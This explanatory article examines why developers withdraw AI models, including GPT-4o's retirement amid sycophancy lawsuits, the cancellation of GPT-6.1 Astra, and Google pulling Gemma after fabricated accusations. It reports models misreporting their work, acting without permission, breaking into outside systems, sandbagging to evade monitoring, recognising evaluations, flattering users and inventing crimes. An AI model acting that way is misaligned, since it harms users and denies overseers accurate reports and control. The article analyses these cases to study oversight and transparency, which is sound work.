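The 0.1 percent usage figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Fortune calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so it may well have had more than 100 million daily users, and more than 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o. The percentage also covers all users, although OpenAI had restored the model only for those who paid. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, for example, 0.1 percent of all users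 would be 2 percent of the people who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small minority.

Paying users protested again in January. One of them, quoted by Nairametrics (2026), complained that GPT-4o now flagged even conversations about Airbnb, while o3 and GPT-4.1 did not. The user concluded that OpenAI had "heavily restricted" the model. A single user's post is weak evidence that OpenAI restricted GPT-4o further before retiring it.

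According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice and image features also stayed, because they run on separate models with a similar base. People could continue their old GPT-4o conversations, but a newer model would answer.

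OpenAI has removed the API versions one by one. Before the January announcement, it had scheduled chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, for removal four days after the model left the app. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of the same page.

| Version of GPT-4o | Date of notice | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
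| chatgpt-4o-latest, API | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Snapshot of May 13, 2024, API | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| Snapshots of August 6 and November 20, 2024, API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) |

Developers protested too. One reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, that the proposed replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary in creative tasks. In October 2026, another developer started a thread there to complain that OpenAI was shutting down the remaining snapshots "without required notice".

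### The lawsuits

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old boy, four of whom had killed themselves. These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that summarizes an Associated Press report. Five of these first eight cases are about people who died, aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

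The plaintiffs call ChatGPT a defective product. In a petition attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), their lawyers list the features they say fostered dependency: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", pressure to keep the conversation going and round-the-clock availability. They also say that all eight cases involve the same product "and even version".

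The plaintiffs' complaint covers more than the April 2025 update, which lasted less than a week. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that the family of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs are right, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o were dangerous too, including the one that OpenAI restored in the rollback and described as more balanced.

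OpenAI called the November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. In its answer to the Raines' suit that month, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, blamed his misuse of the product, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both the Raines' account and OpenAI's could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still encourage a suicidal person elsewhere in a long conversation. The courts will have to decide what the full transcripts show and whether a safer design would have changed the outcome.

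On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 state cases together for joint handling in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI had supported this, while Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and First County Bank had opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel suit over the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

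The litigation has grown since GPT-4o left ChatGPT. In July, lawyers told the San Francisco court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By December 1, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift expected the cases to take years, and the courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

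On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Some newer private suits are not about sycophancy. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

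### Was the retirement about usage or liability?

OpenAI presented the retirement as the end of a little-used product, and good evidence supports that explanation. The company first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early August 2025 to simplify its menu, before the Raines or the other plaintiffs had sued. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it also removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, which had no comparable reputation for flattery. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that every extra model in a consumer app needs support, testing and safety monitoring and takes up computing capacity.

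On the other reading, OpenAI retired GPT-4o to limit future legal claims, though it could not undo claims over past conversations. Each additional month the model stayed in ChatGPT could have led to new lawsuits, and after the first ones OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it had not known of the danger.

The short notice gives this reading some support. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but users got 15 days. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, citing "limited usage" for both. But the three models retired alongside GPT-4o also got 15 days, so OpenAI may have been giving less notice in general at the time.

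OpenAI issued so many retirement notices and faced so many lawsuits that some of the dates were bound to fall close together, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. OpenAI announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest 12 days after the seven November suits, and the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT one day before the hearing on joining the cases. It gave notice for the last API snapshots on the day that the eight states sued. But OpenAI often retires models. In November 2025 alone, it issued three notices within five days, two of which had nothing to do with GPT-4o.

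OpenAI's decision to leave GPT-4o in the API also proves little. The people in these lawsuits had used ChatGPT, so removing GPT-4o from the app would have dealt with most of the legal risk, though a company worried about the model's safety might have switched it off everywhere. In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "deserves special context" but mentioned neither the flattery problem nor the lawsuits. That omission is no more helpful, because a company in litigation would probably avoid both subjects whatever its reasons for the retirement.

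Both motives probably played a part. Low usage explains why OpenAI had to retire GPT-4o eventually, but it doesn't explain as well why the company gave devoted, paying customers only two weeks' notice after keeping the model for them since August. The lawsuits could explain that, and so could a sincere belief that GPT-4o was bad for some of the people most attached to it. Figures for how much paying users used each model would help separate these explanations. So would OpenAI's internal messages about the decision, which the plaintiffs may be able to demand.

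### What outsiders learned from the rollback and the retirement

OpenAI disclosed far more about its reasoning when it rolled GPT-4o back than when it retired the model. After the rollback, it described how it had trained the April update, which checks it had run and why it had overruled its testers. For the retirement, it published one usage figure and a general remark about focus. It gave no test results showing whether GPT-5.2 flattered or endangered people less than GPT-4o, although families and regulators needed that information most. In May 2025 it had promised to explain the known limitations of new updates, but this promise did not cover retirements.

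The difference is understandable from OpenAI's point of view. In May 2025 it was describing a mistake it had already fixed, and no family had yet sued it over GPT-4o. By January 2026, anything it wrote about the model's faults could have helped the plaintiffs.

Researchers could not rerun the April update once the rollback was complete, but they could still query GPT-4o through the API after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. Until January 14, 2027, they can give the same prompts to the two remaining snapshots and to newer models and compare how often each one flatters the user. This comparison would provide some evidence about GPT-4o in general, but less about the conversations in the lawsuits, because both snapshots date from 2024 and OpenAI kept updating the ChatGPT version after that.

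## What do outsiders learn when a model is stopped before release?

When a developer stops a model before release, outsiders mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. Released models leave more evidence. Tay's tweets could be read, and researchers can query two snapshots of GPT-4o until January 2027. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on September 28, 2026, left the public nothing to read or test, and OpenAI explained the decision in brief remarks to journalists. Companies have published much more about models they restricted for being dangerously capable, and some outsiders can use those models.

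### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, on September 3, 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the launch because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing.

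Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. Jain said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other more serious, because someone who leaves an agent to work alone relies partly on the agent's own report to find out whether it did anything unapproved.

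OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. The improvement on difficult tasks may have had the same cause as the problem with permission. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. An agent that rarely gives up will finish more tasks but also have more chances to go beyond what the user allowed.

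Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release, Beaumont that it was delaying it, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought a later launch was still possible. So far Zeff has been right, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17.

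Some retellings also made the model sound worse than Jain had. Gangwar wrote that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, while Zeff's article describes it as not always honest with users about its actions. Without a transcript or a test result, readers cannot tell which description is fairer.

### What OpenAI left out

Jain's reported remarks contain no scores, so nobody outside can tell how large the regressions were. OpenAI's launch page for the previous model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 Astra took the same test, a result of either 1 percent or 40 percent would have been a regression, but 1 percent would suggest that OpenAI was very cautious, while 40 percent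 would suggest that it could hardly have released the model.

OpenAI normally publishes such results in a system card, its report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding work, obeying restrictions, and outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. But OpenAI describes its website for these cards, *Deployment safety*, as covering deployed models, which excludes a cancelled model. In late November, the site's recent updates included a card for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for its sibling, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Terra card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so OpenAI had a test for this kind of dishonesty and a place to report the results.

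Publishing results also makes it possible to correct them. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added the important caveat that a score of 0 percent, meaning no failures in a test, does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Outsiders cannot ask for similar clarifications when scores are never published.

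It is also unclear whether any outside evaluator saw GPT-6.1 Astra. The press accounts mention only internal testing, but outside testers often get a model weeks before its launch. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about three weeks before the public did. If GPT-6.1 Astra was on a similar timetable, some testers might already have had it when OpenAI cancelled it.

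Such testers can discover things the company has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that ran without the separate programs that normally block dangerous biology requests. This variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if the blocking programs had failed. The public knows about the flaw and the fix because SecureBio published its findings itself.

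OpenAI has been no clearer about whether it stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, kept it for research or deleted it. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Jain saying that development should be safe inside the company as well as for users, but her remarks in the press do not cover what happened to the model. Internal use matters because cancelling a launch mainly protects customers, and an agent that acts without permission can still do damage while employees are using it.

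OpenAI could have filled some of these gaps in November, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In the safety highlights he summarizes, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra and does not mention GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

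That fault resembles the dishonesty Jain had described. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than the last version on sale in a similar way. These decisions are consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, but if the two were close, OpenAI had lowered its standard. Scores for both models on the same tests would largely settle the question.

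### Does the cancellation show that testing works?

The cancellation is good evidence that internal testing can stop a launch. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI overruled expert testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off. By September 2026, it was measuring honesty and respect for permission directly, so its researchers had results to support their concerns.

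OpenAI also gave up the chance to announce GPT-6.1 Astra at its developer conference the next day, as Gangwar points out. But it gave up less than a company with an aging product would have. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before.

The decision was also convenient for OpenAI's reputation. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. Releasing a model known to act without permission would have been hard to defend that week. Because safety and reputation both favored cancelling, outsiders can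 learn little from the case about what OpenAI would do if the two conflicted.

The main objection is that the public has only the company's summary. OpenAI chose which regressions to name and how to describe them. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Jain had given the newspaper an interview, so OpenAI was not trying to hide the decision by then, but it might not have announced it unprompted.

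Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, had made a more general version of this objection in July, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into his company's systems. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," he said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

To work out how often testing should have stopped a launch but did not, outsiders would need comparable test results for the models OpenAI released and the ones it held back. They cannot work this out from one cancellation, even if they take Jain entirely at her word.

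Mowshowitz also worries about the tests themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. If he is right, a future model with the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra could pass the tests.

### The model that OpenAI paused in July 2026

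OpenAI had been more open two months earlier about another model that the public had never used. On July 20, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an unnamed internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had already announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

OpenAI paused access to the model during limited internal use after staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's existing tests had not captured. It turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training and added a system that monitors whole working sessions, then restored access for a limited group of staff. Outsiders learned of the pause only when OpenAI published its account, by which time the model had been back in use for several weeks.

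The post describes individual incidents, the fixes and some of the problems that remained. OpenAI also replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gave no counts and did not say who rated the severity. Outsiders can judge whether the fixes sound sensible, but not how well they worked.

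OpenAI disclosed this incident separately from the intrusion at Hugging Face, which it attributed to its models a day later. It shut down a research model after the intrusion.

The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior, so it should introduce models gradually and keep monitoring them. This is a reasonable argument for limited internal use, but it also means a model's most informative failures may happen before any outsider knows the model exists.

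OpenAI may have written more about the July model than about GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a fix to describe, as it also had after rolling back GPT-4o. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could promise only that future models would be safer.

### Restricting a model because it is dangerous

Developers also hold back models that are too good at something dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically over such concerns.

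In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

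The public therefore got a limited version, which at launch could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but was blocked from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted users in the Daybreak program were to get more functions later. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that OpenAI also released the model to businesses first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

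Anthropic offers one underlying model as two products. Only organizations it has vetted, including Apple, can use Claude Mythos, according to MacRumors (2026). Claude Fable is the public version and has stronger safeguards. When Anthropic first released a safer version of Mythos in June 2026, product manager Dianne Penn called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic chose this arrangement itself, whereas Fable 5 was suspended on government orders.

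*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, complains that every lab now has a model the post's readers cannot use. But the companies are open about the locked functions and even advertise them. Outsiders know why OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra, and they know roughly how strong it is because the company published its perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Partners with access can also notice if the company has exaggerated.

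OpenAI also published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The findings received press attention, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note on the launch, presented the decline in monitorability alongside the model's benchmark results. OpenAI could evidently restrict a dangerous ability and still report bad behavior in the same model.

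The practice goes back at least to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released increasingly large versions, ending with the full model that November. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Once the full model was out, anyone could download the weights and judge for themselves.

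### When caution can hide embarrassment

OpenAI has good reason to withhold instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers, along with the functions that produce them, because attackers could use them to harm others. A figure for how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work seems much harder to misuse, and customers could use it to judge how far to trust related models. A dangerous capability can therefore justify keeping a model from the public, but it rarely justifies withholding a summary of how the model behaved.

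Capability and misbehavior can be hard to separate, as with the persistence of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's protections against harmful hacking by GPT-6 Astra cover both misuse by users and cases where the model itself goes wrong. If a model was too capable to release and had also misbehaved, its developer could truthfully give the first reason and never mention the second.

A developer would also have a motive to do this, because calling a model "too dangerous" implies that the technology is powerful, while calling it "dishonest" implies that the company has failed to control it. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the less flattering explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra.

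Vetted access can hide embarrassing behavior even when the developer doesn't intend it to. A company that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software has little reason to publish what else it notices about the model. Independent researchers who have only Fable cannot always tell whether the underlying model lacks a behavior or a safeguard is blocking it. SecureBio avoided this problem with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards.

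## How can outsiders tell why a model was withdrawn?

Outsiders can rarely prove why a developer withdrew a model, but they can often rule out some explanations by looking at when the developer acted, who lost access, whether the same behavior continued elsewhere, whether a fix followed and what the developer published. For example, the public evidence suggests that Google removed its model Gemma from a website for software developers in October 2025 at least partly because it was worried about its reputation, its legal position or both. The evidence doesn't show how much Google also wanted to prevent harm.

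### Five explanations and what they predict

A developer may withdraw a model to prevent harm, protect its reputation, reduce its legal exposure, cut computing costs or move customers to a new product. Several of these reasons can apply at once, as they probably did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

| Main reason | Timing | Who loses access | Same behavior in other products | Fix | What the company publishes |
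|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Soon after staff learn of the danger, even if the public has not | Everyone who could cause or suffer the harm | The company looks for it and tries to stop it | Yes, before the model returns | What went wrong, with test results |
| Protecting reputation | Soon after bad publicity | Mainly the general public | May continue where few people notice | Perhaps only for the embarrassing cases | A short statement that plays the problem down |
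| Reducing legal exposure | Soon after a complaint, lawsuit or official inquiry | Users whose access could lead to claims | The company stops it wherever someone could sue | At least for the people who complained | Very little, and no admission of fault |
| Saving computing costs | When usage falls or capacity runs short | Everyone, or new and free users first | Continues, because behavior was not the reason | None | Usage or capacity figures and a shutdown date |
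| Moving customers | Around the launch of a successor | Everyone on the old version | Continues if the successor shares it | None needed | Instructions for switching |

Timing is most useful for recognizing withdrawals motivated by cost or a new product, since companies usually plan those. It is less useful for telling whether a company was responding to harm, reputational risk or legal risk, because a scandal can raise all three in the same week.

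A later fix is limited evidence of why a model was withdrawn. Google changed Gemini's image model before letting it depict people again, but a company worried only about embarrassment would have done the same. Who keeps access can be better evidence. For example, X limited Grok's public image tools, but the separate Grok app stayed open.

### What happened to Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models. When Google launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, people could download it, use it through the API or try it in AI Studio, a website where developers experiment with models. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3*, invited readers to "explore its full potential" in AI Studio.

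At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, brought up Gemma's false claim that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, were a known issue and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

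The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a second fabrication. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had made up an accusation by a state trooper during one of her campaigns. It got the year of the campaign wrong by more than a decade, and its links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn told Google to "shut it down until you can control it" and gave the company a week to explain how this had happened, what it had done about political bias, which safeguards had failed and how it would prevent a repeat.

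Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on October 31. In a post on X, quoted in TheFly's *Google says Gemma no longer available on AI Studio*, Google cited reports that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions in AI Studio. It wrote that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool and was ending access there "to prevent this confusion". Developers could still use the model through the API, and anyone could still download it.

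On November 6, another Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, answered Blackburn's letter. According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), he called the hallucinations technical issues that affect people across the political spectrum, and said she could check this by putting a different name in the question. In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had not contained Gemma, because developers had already built it into hundreds of other products. She accused the company of ignoring the problem until it needed to "save face".

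Gemma returned to AI Studio five months after the removal, when Google released two Gemma 4 models there and in the API on April 2, 2026. Google then emailed developers that it would remove Gemma 3 from the API and that they should switch by April 30, according to a forum post, *Question regarding Gemma 4 E2B and E4B endpoints*. Developers reported in another thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, that their requests to Gemma 3 had started to fail. Downloaded copies still work. Google counted more than 400 million downloads across all generations of Gemma by April 2026, according to CMOtech's *Google launches Gemma 4 open AI models for devices* (2026).

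### Testing the explanations

The October removal does not look like an attempt to move customers to a new product, because Gemma 4 was still five months away. Saving computing costs is not a much more convincing explanation, since Google kept running Gemma 3 for API users, some of whom paid nothing.

Google's routine shutdowns also differed from Gemma's removal from AI Studio in that users got advance notice. Four days after the removal, Google announced shutdown dates for 13 older model names in its API changelog, with two to five weeks' notice. Gemma's users in AI Studio got no such notice. The changelog doesn't mention the removal, but it doesn't mention the end of Gemma 3 in the API either, so the omission proves little.

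By contrast, cost and a new product are a good explanation for why Google removed Gemma 3 from the API. Google had just launched a successor and gave developers a deadline for switching. In *Gemma 3 discontinued*, one developer complained about getting two models in place of five, with less than a month's notice. Google withdrew the same model twice, apparently for different reasons.

Concern for its reputation best fits Google's October removal of Gemma from AI Studio. Google acted two days after the hearing and one day after the letter. According to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, Gemma was most accessible there, so the removal meant that people without programming skills could no longer easily produce another embarrassing answer. Google's own reason fits less well, because users of AI Studio already had to declare that they were developers, and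 real developers lost access too. Google also did not explain in its changelog why Gemma 4 would cause less confusion on the same website.

Legal exposure fits the timing about as well. Starbuck sued Google for defamation on October 22, nine days before the removal. In the United States, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that Google's conduct might meet this standard if it kept publishing the claims after learning they were false. Google learned from Blackburn's letter that the story about her was false.

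However, a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had reason to act sooner. Starbuck says Google's legal department received written complaints from him on July 31 and August 12, but Gemma stayed in AI Studio until the end of October. The complaints may not have mentioned Gemma. The court had not seen them when it let his suit proceed (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Leaving the API open was also a legal risk, because Gemma could still produce the same falsehoods there. Google might have blocked questions about Blackburn and Starbuck in the API without announcing it. Until the API was shut down, outsiders could have checked by asking the API and a downloaded copy the same questions.

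Google may also have wanted to prevent harm. A member of the public is more likely than a developer to believe an invented criminal record, so removing the model from AI Studio would protect some people even if the API stayed open. But Blackburn complained that Google had not explained how it would stop the model from doing the same thing again. And if few ordinary people used AI Studio, the removal prevented little harm, while one senator's experience with the model had badly embarrassed Google.

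Blackburn wrote that Gemini, another Google product, did not invent accusations when given the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent false accusations, but it also supports Google's claim that it holds its consumer products to a higher standard, and a single question is weak evidence for either view.

Starbuck alleges that several Google products spread falsehoods about him for nearly two years. James Keene, an author who says he used to work for the FBI, alleges that the AI summaries in Google's search results falsely described him as serving a life sentence. In his amended complaint, he says that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Neither man has proved his case. If they are right, Google removed Gemma from a niche website while similar falsehoods reached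 a much larger audience. That would be evidence that preventing harm was not Google's main reason for the removal, but only weak evidence, because no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations.

Asking the model itself does not help, because it normally has no access to its developer's internal discussions and its account of them is probably a hallucination. Starbuck's complaint reports that Gemini "admitted" Google had engineered it to damage people like him. Volokh dismissed such statements as red herrings. Adams allowed them at this early stage, but only because the court had to assume they might be true. *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of the case by Volokh and Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain as unusually permissive.

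### How much should one fact change the odds?

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to estimate why a company withdrew a model. Suppose an observer thinks the company was equally likely to have acted mainly for its reputation or mainly to prevent harm, so the odds are 1 to 1. The observer then learns that the company kept the API open.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that companies acting for their reputation keep the API open 80 percent of the time, and companies acting to prevent harm do so 20 percent of the time. The fact is then four times as likely under the reputational motive:

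new odds = old odds × (80% ÷ 20%) = 1 × 4 = 4 to 1

If reputation and harm prevention were the only possible main reasons, the chance that it was reputation would rise from 50 to 80 percent. An observer who had started at 4 to 1 in favor of harm prevention would now consider the two equally likely.

For Gemma, the ratio should probably be lower than four. Many people already had copies of the model, so closing the API would have done little to contain any harm, and even a company that cared only about harm might have left it open. If such companies left it open 60 percent of the time, the odds would rise only to 4 to 3. Nobody has measured these percentages, so reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

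Outsiders can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a company is twice as likely to act within a day of a complaint if its motive is reputational. Doubling the odds again, from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1, would be correct only if speed and the open API are independent once the motive is known. They probably are not, because a company can close a web page in a day but would normally give API customers more time.

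### Mixed motives and internal records

The calculation compares possible main reasons for the withdrawal, but a company may not have a main reason. An engineer at Google could have supported the removal because Gemma was spreading falsehoods, a lawyer because of Starbuck's suit and a press officer because of the hearing. Staff may also have disagreed about whether to remove it at all. The same problem arises in defamation law. As Adams explains, Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the statements, which is harder than attributing it to Google as a whole.

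A reputational motive can still lead to a safe decision. After October 31, members of the public could no longer use Gemma in AI Studio to ask about a real person's crimes, whatever Google's reasons for removing the model. The motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next time. If Google acted only because a senator had complained, it may not act on a similar fault when the victim is less powerful.

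Internal documents could settle much of this:

- **The first proposal to remove Gemma.** If staff had decided on the removal before October 29, the hearing and the letter did not cause it. If they first proposed it on October 30, routine planning is very unlikely.
- **The options that staff rejected.** Their reasons for keeping the API open would show whether they thought developers faced less risk, wanted to avoid angering customers or never considered the question.
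- **Test results.** These would show how often Gemma invented crimes, and when Google found out.
- **Usage and cost figures for AI Studio.** If Gemma cost almost nothing to run there, saving money was not the reason.
- **The decision to bring Gemma back.** Staff acting to prevent harm would probably have required Gemma 4 to pass a test for false accusations first.

Messages from before the hearing would be the most reliable, because people choose their words more carefully once they expect a senator or a judge to read them. Starbuck's lawyers may obtain some of these records. According to Adams, one way Starbuck could prove his case is to show that his complaints reached the people responsible for Google's AI outputs and that they could have acted but did not. Messages about those complaints could also show what worried Google's staff in the weeks before they removed Gemma.

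## What can researchers no longer check once a model is retired?

After a developer retires a hosted model, researchers can no longer repeat published experiments on it or run new ones. They can still recheck any answers the original team saved and try the same test on another model. By June 2026, more than 7,000 papers in language research alone had used a model that its provider had since shut down. The studies behind such counts measure lost access and do not show that any developer retired a model to hide something.

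### What saved answers can settle

To re-run an experiment, a researcher sends the same prompts to the same model with the same settings and compares the results. The answers will rarely match word for word, because a model's replies usually vary from run to run, but the averages should be close. Running the experiment on a different model answers the separate question of whether the conclusion holds more widely.

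In a hypothetical audit, a university team tests a hosted model that companies use to screen job applicants. The team submits each of 100 résumés five times under each of 20 names, 10 common among white Americans and 10 common among Black Americans. The model returns 10,000 scores on a scale from 1 to 10, and résumés with white-sounding names score 0.4 points higher on average. The team publishes every prompt and answer, and a year later the developer retires the model.

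Other researchers can still use the 10,000 answers to recalculate the averages, look for mistakes, and check whether a handful of résumés produced most of the gap. They can work out how many applicants would have missed a cutoff of 7 points. They can also estimate how much the scores vary by chance, because the team repeated each request. None of this would be possible if the team had published only the averages.

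But researchers cannot ask a retired model anything the team didn't ask. The developer might object that the model had responded to the age or social class that the chosen names also suggested. To find out, researchers would need to try new names on the model. An employer might claim it had told the model to ignore names, and nobody could now check whether that instruction worked.

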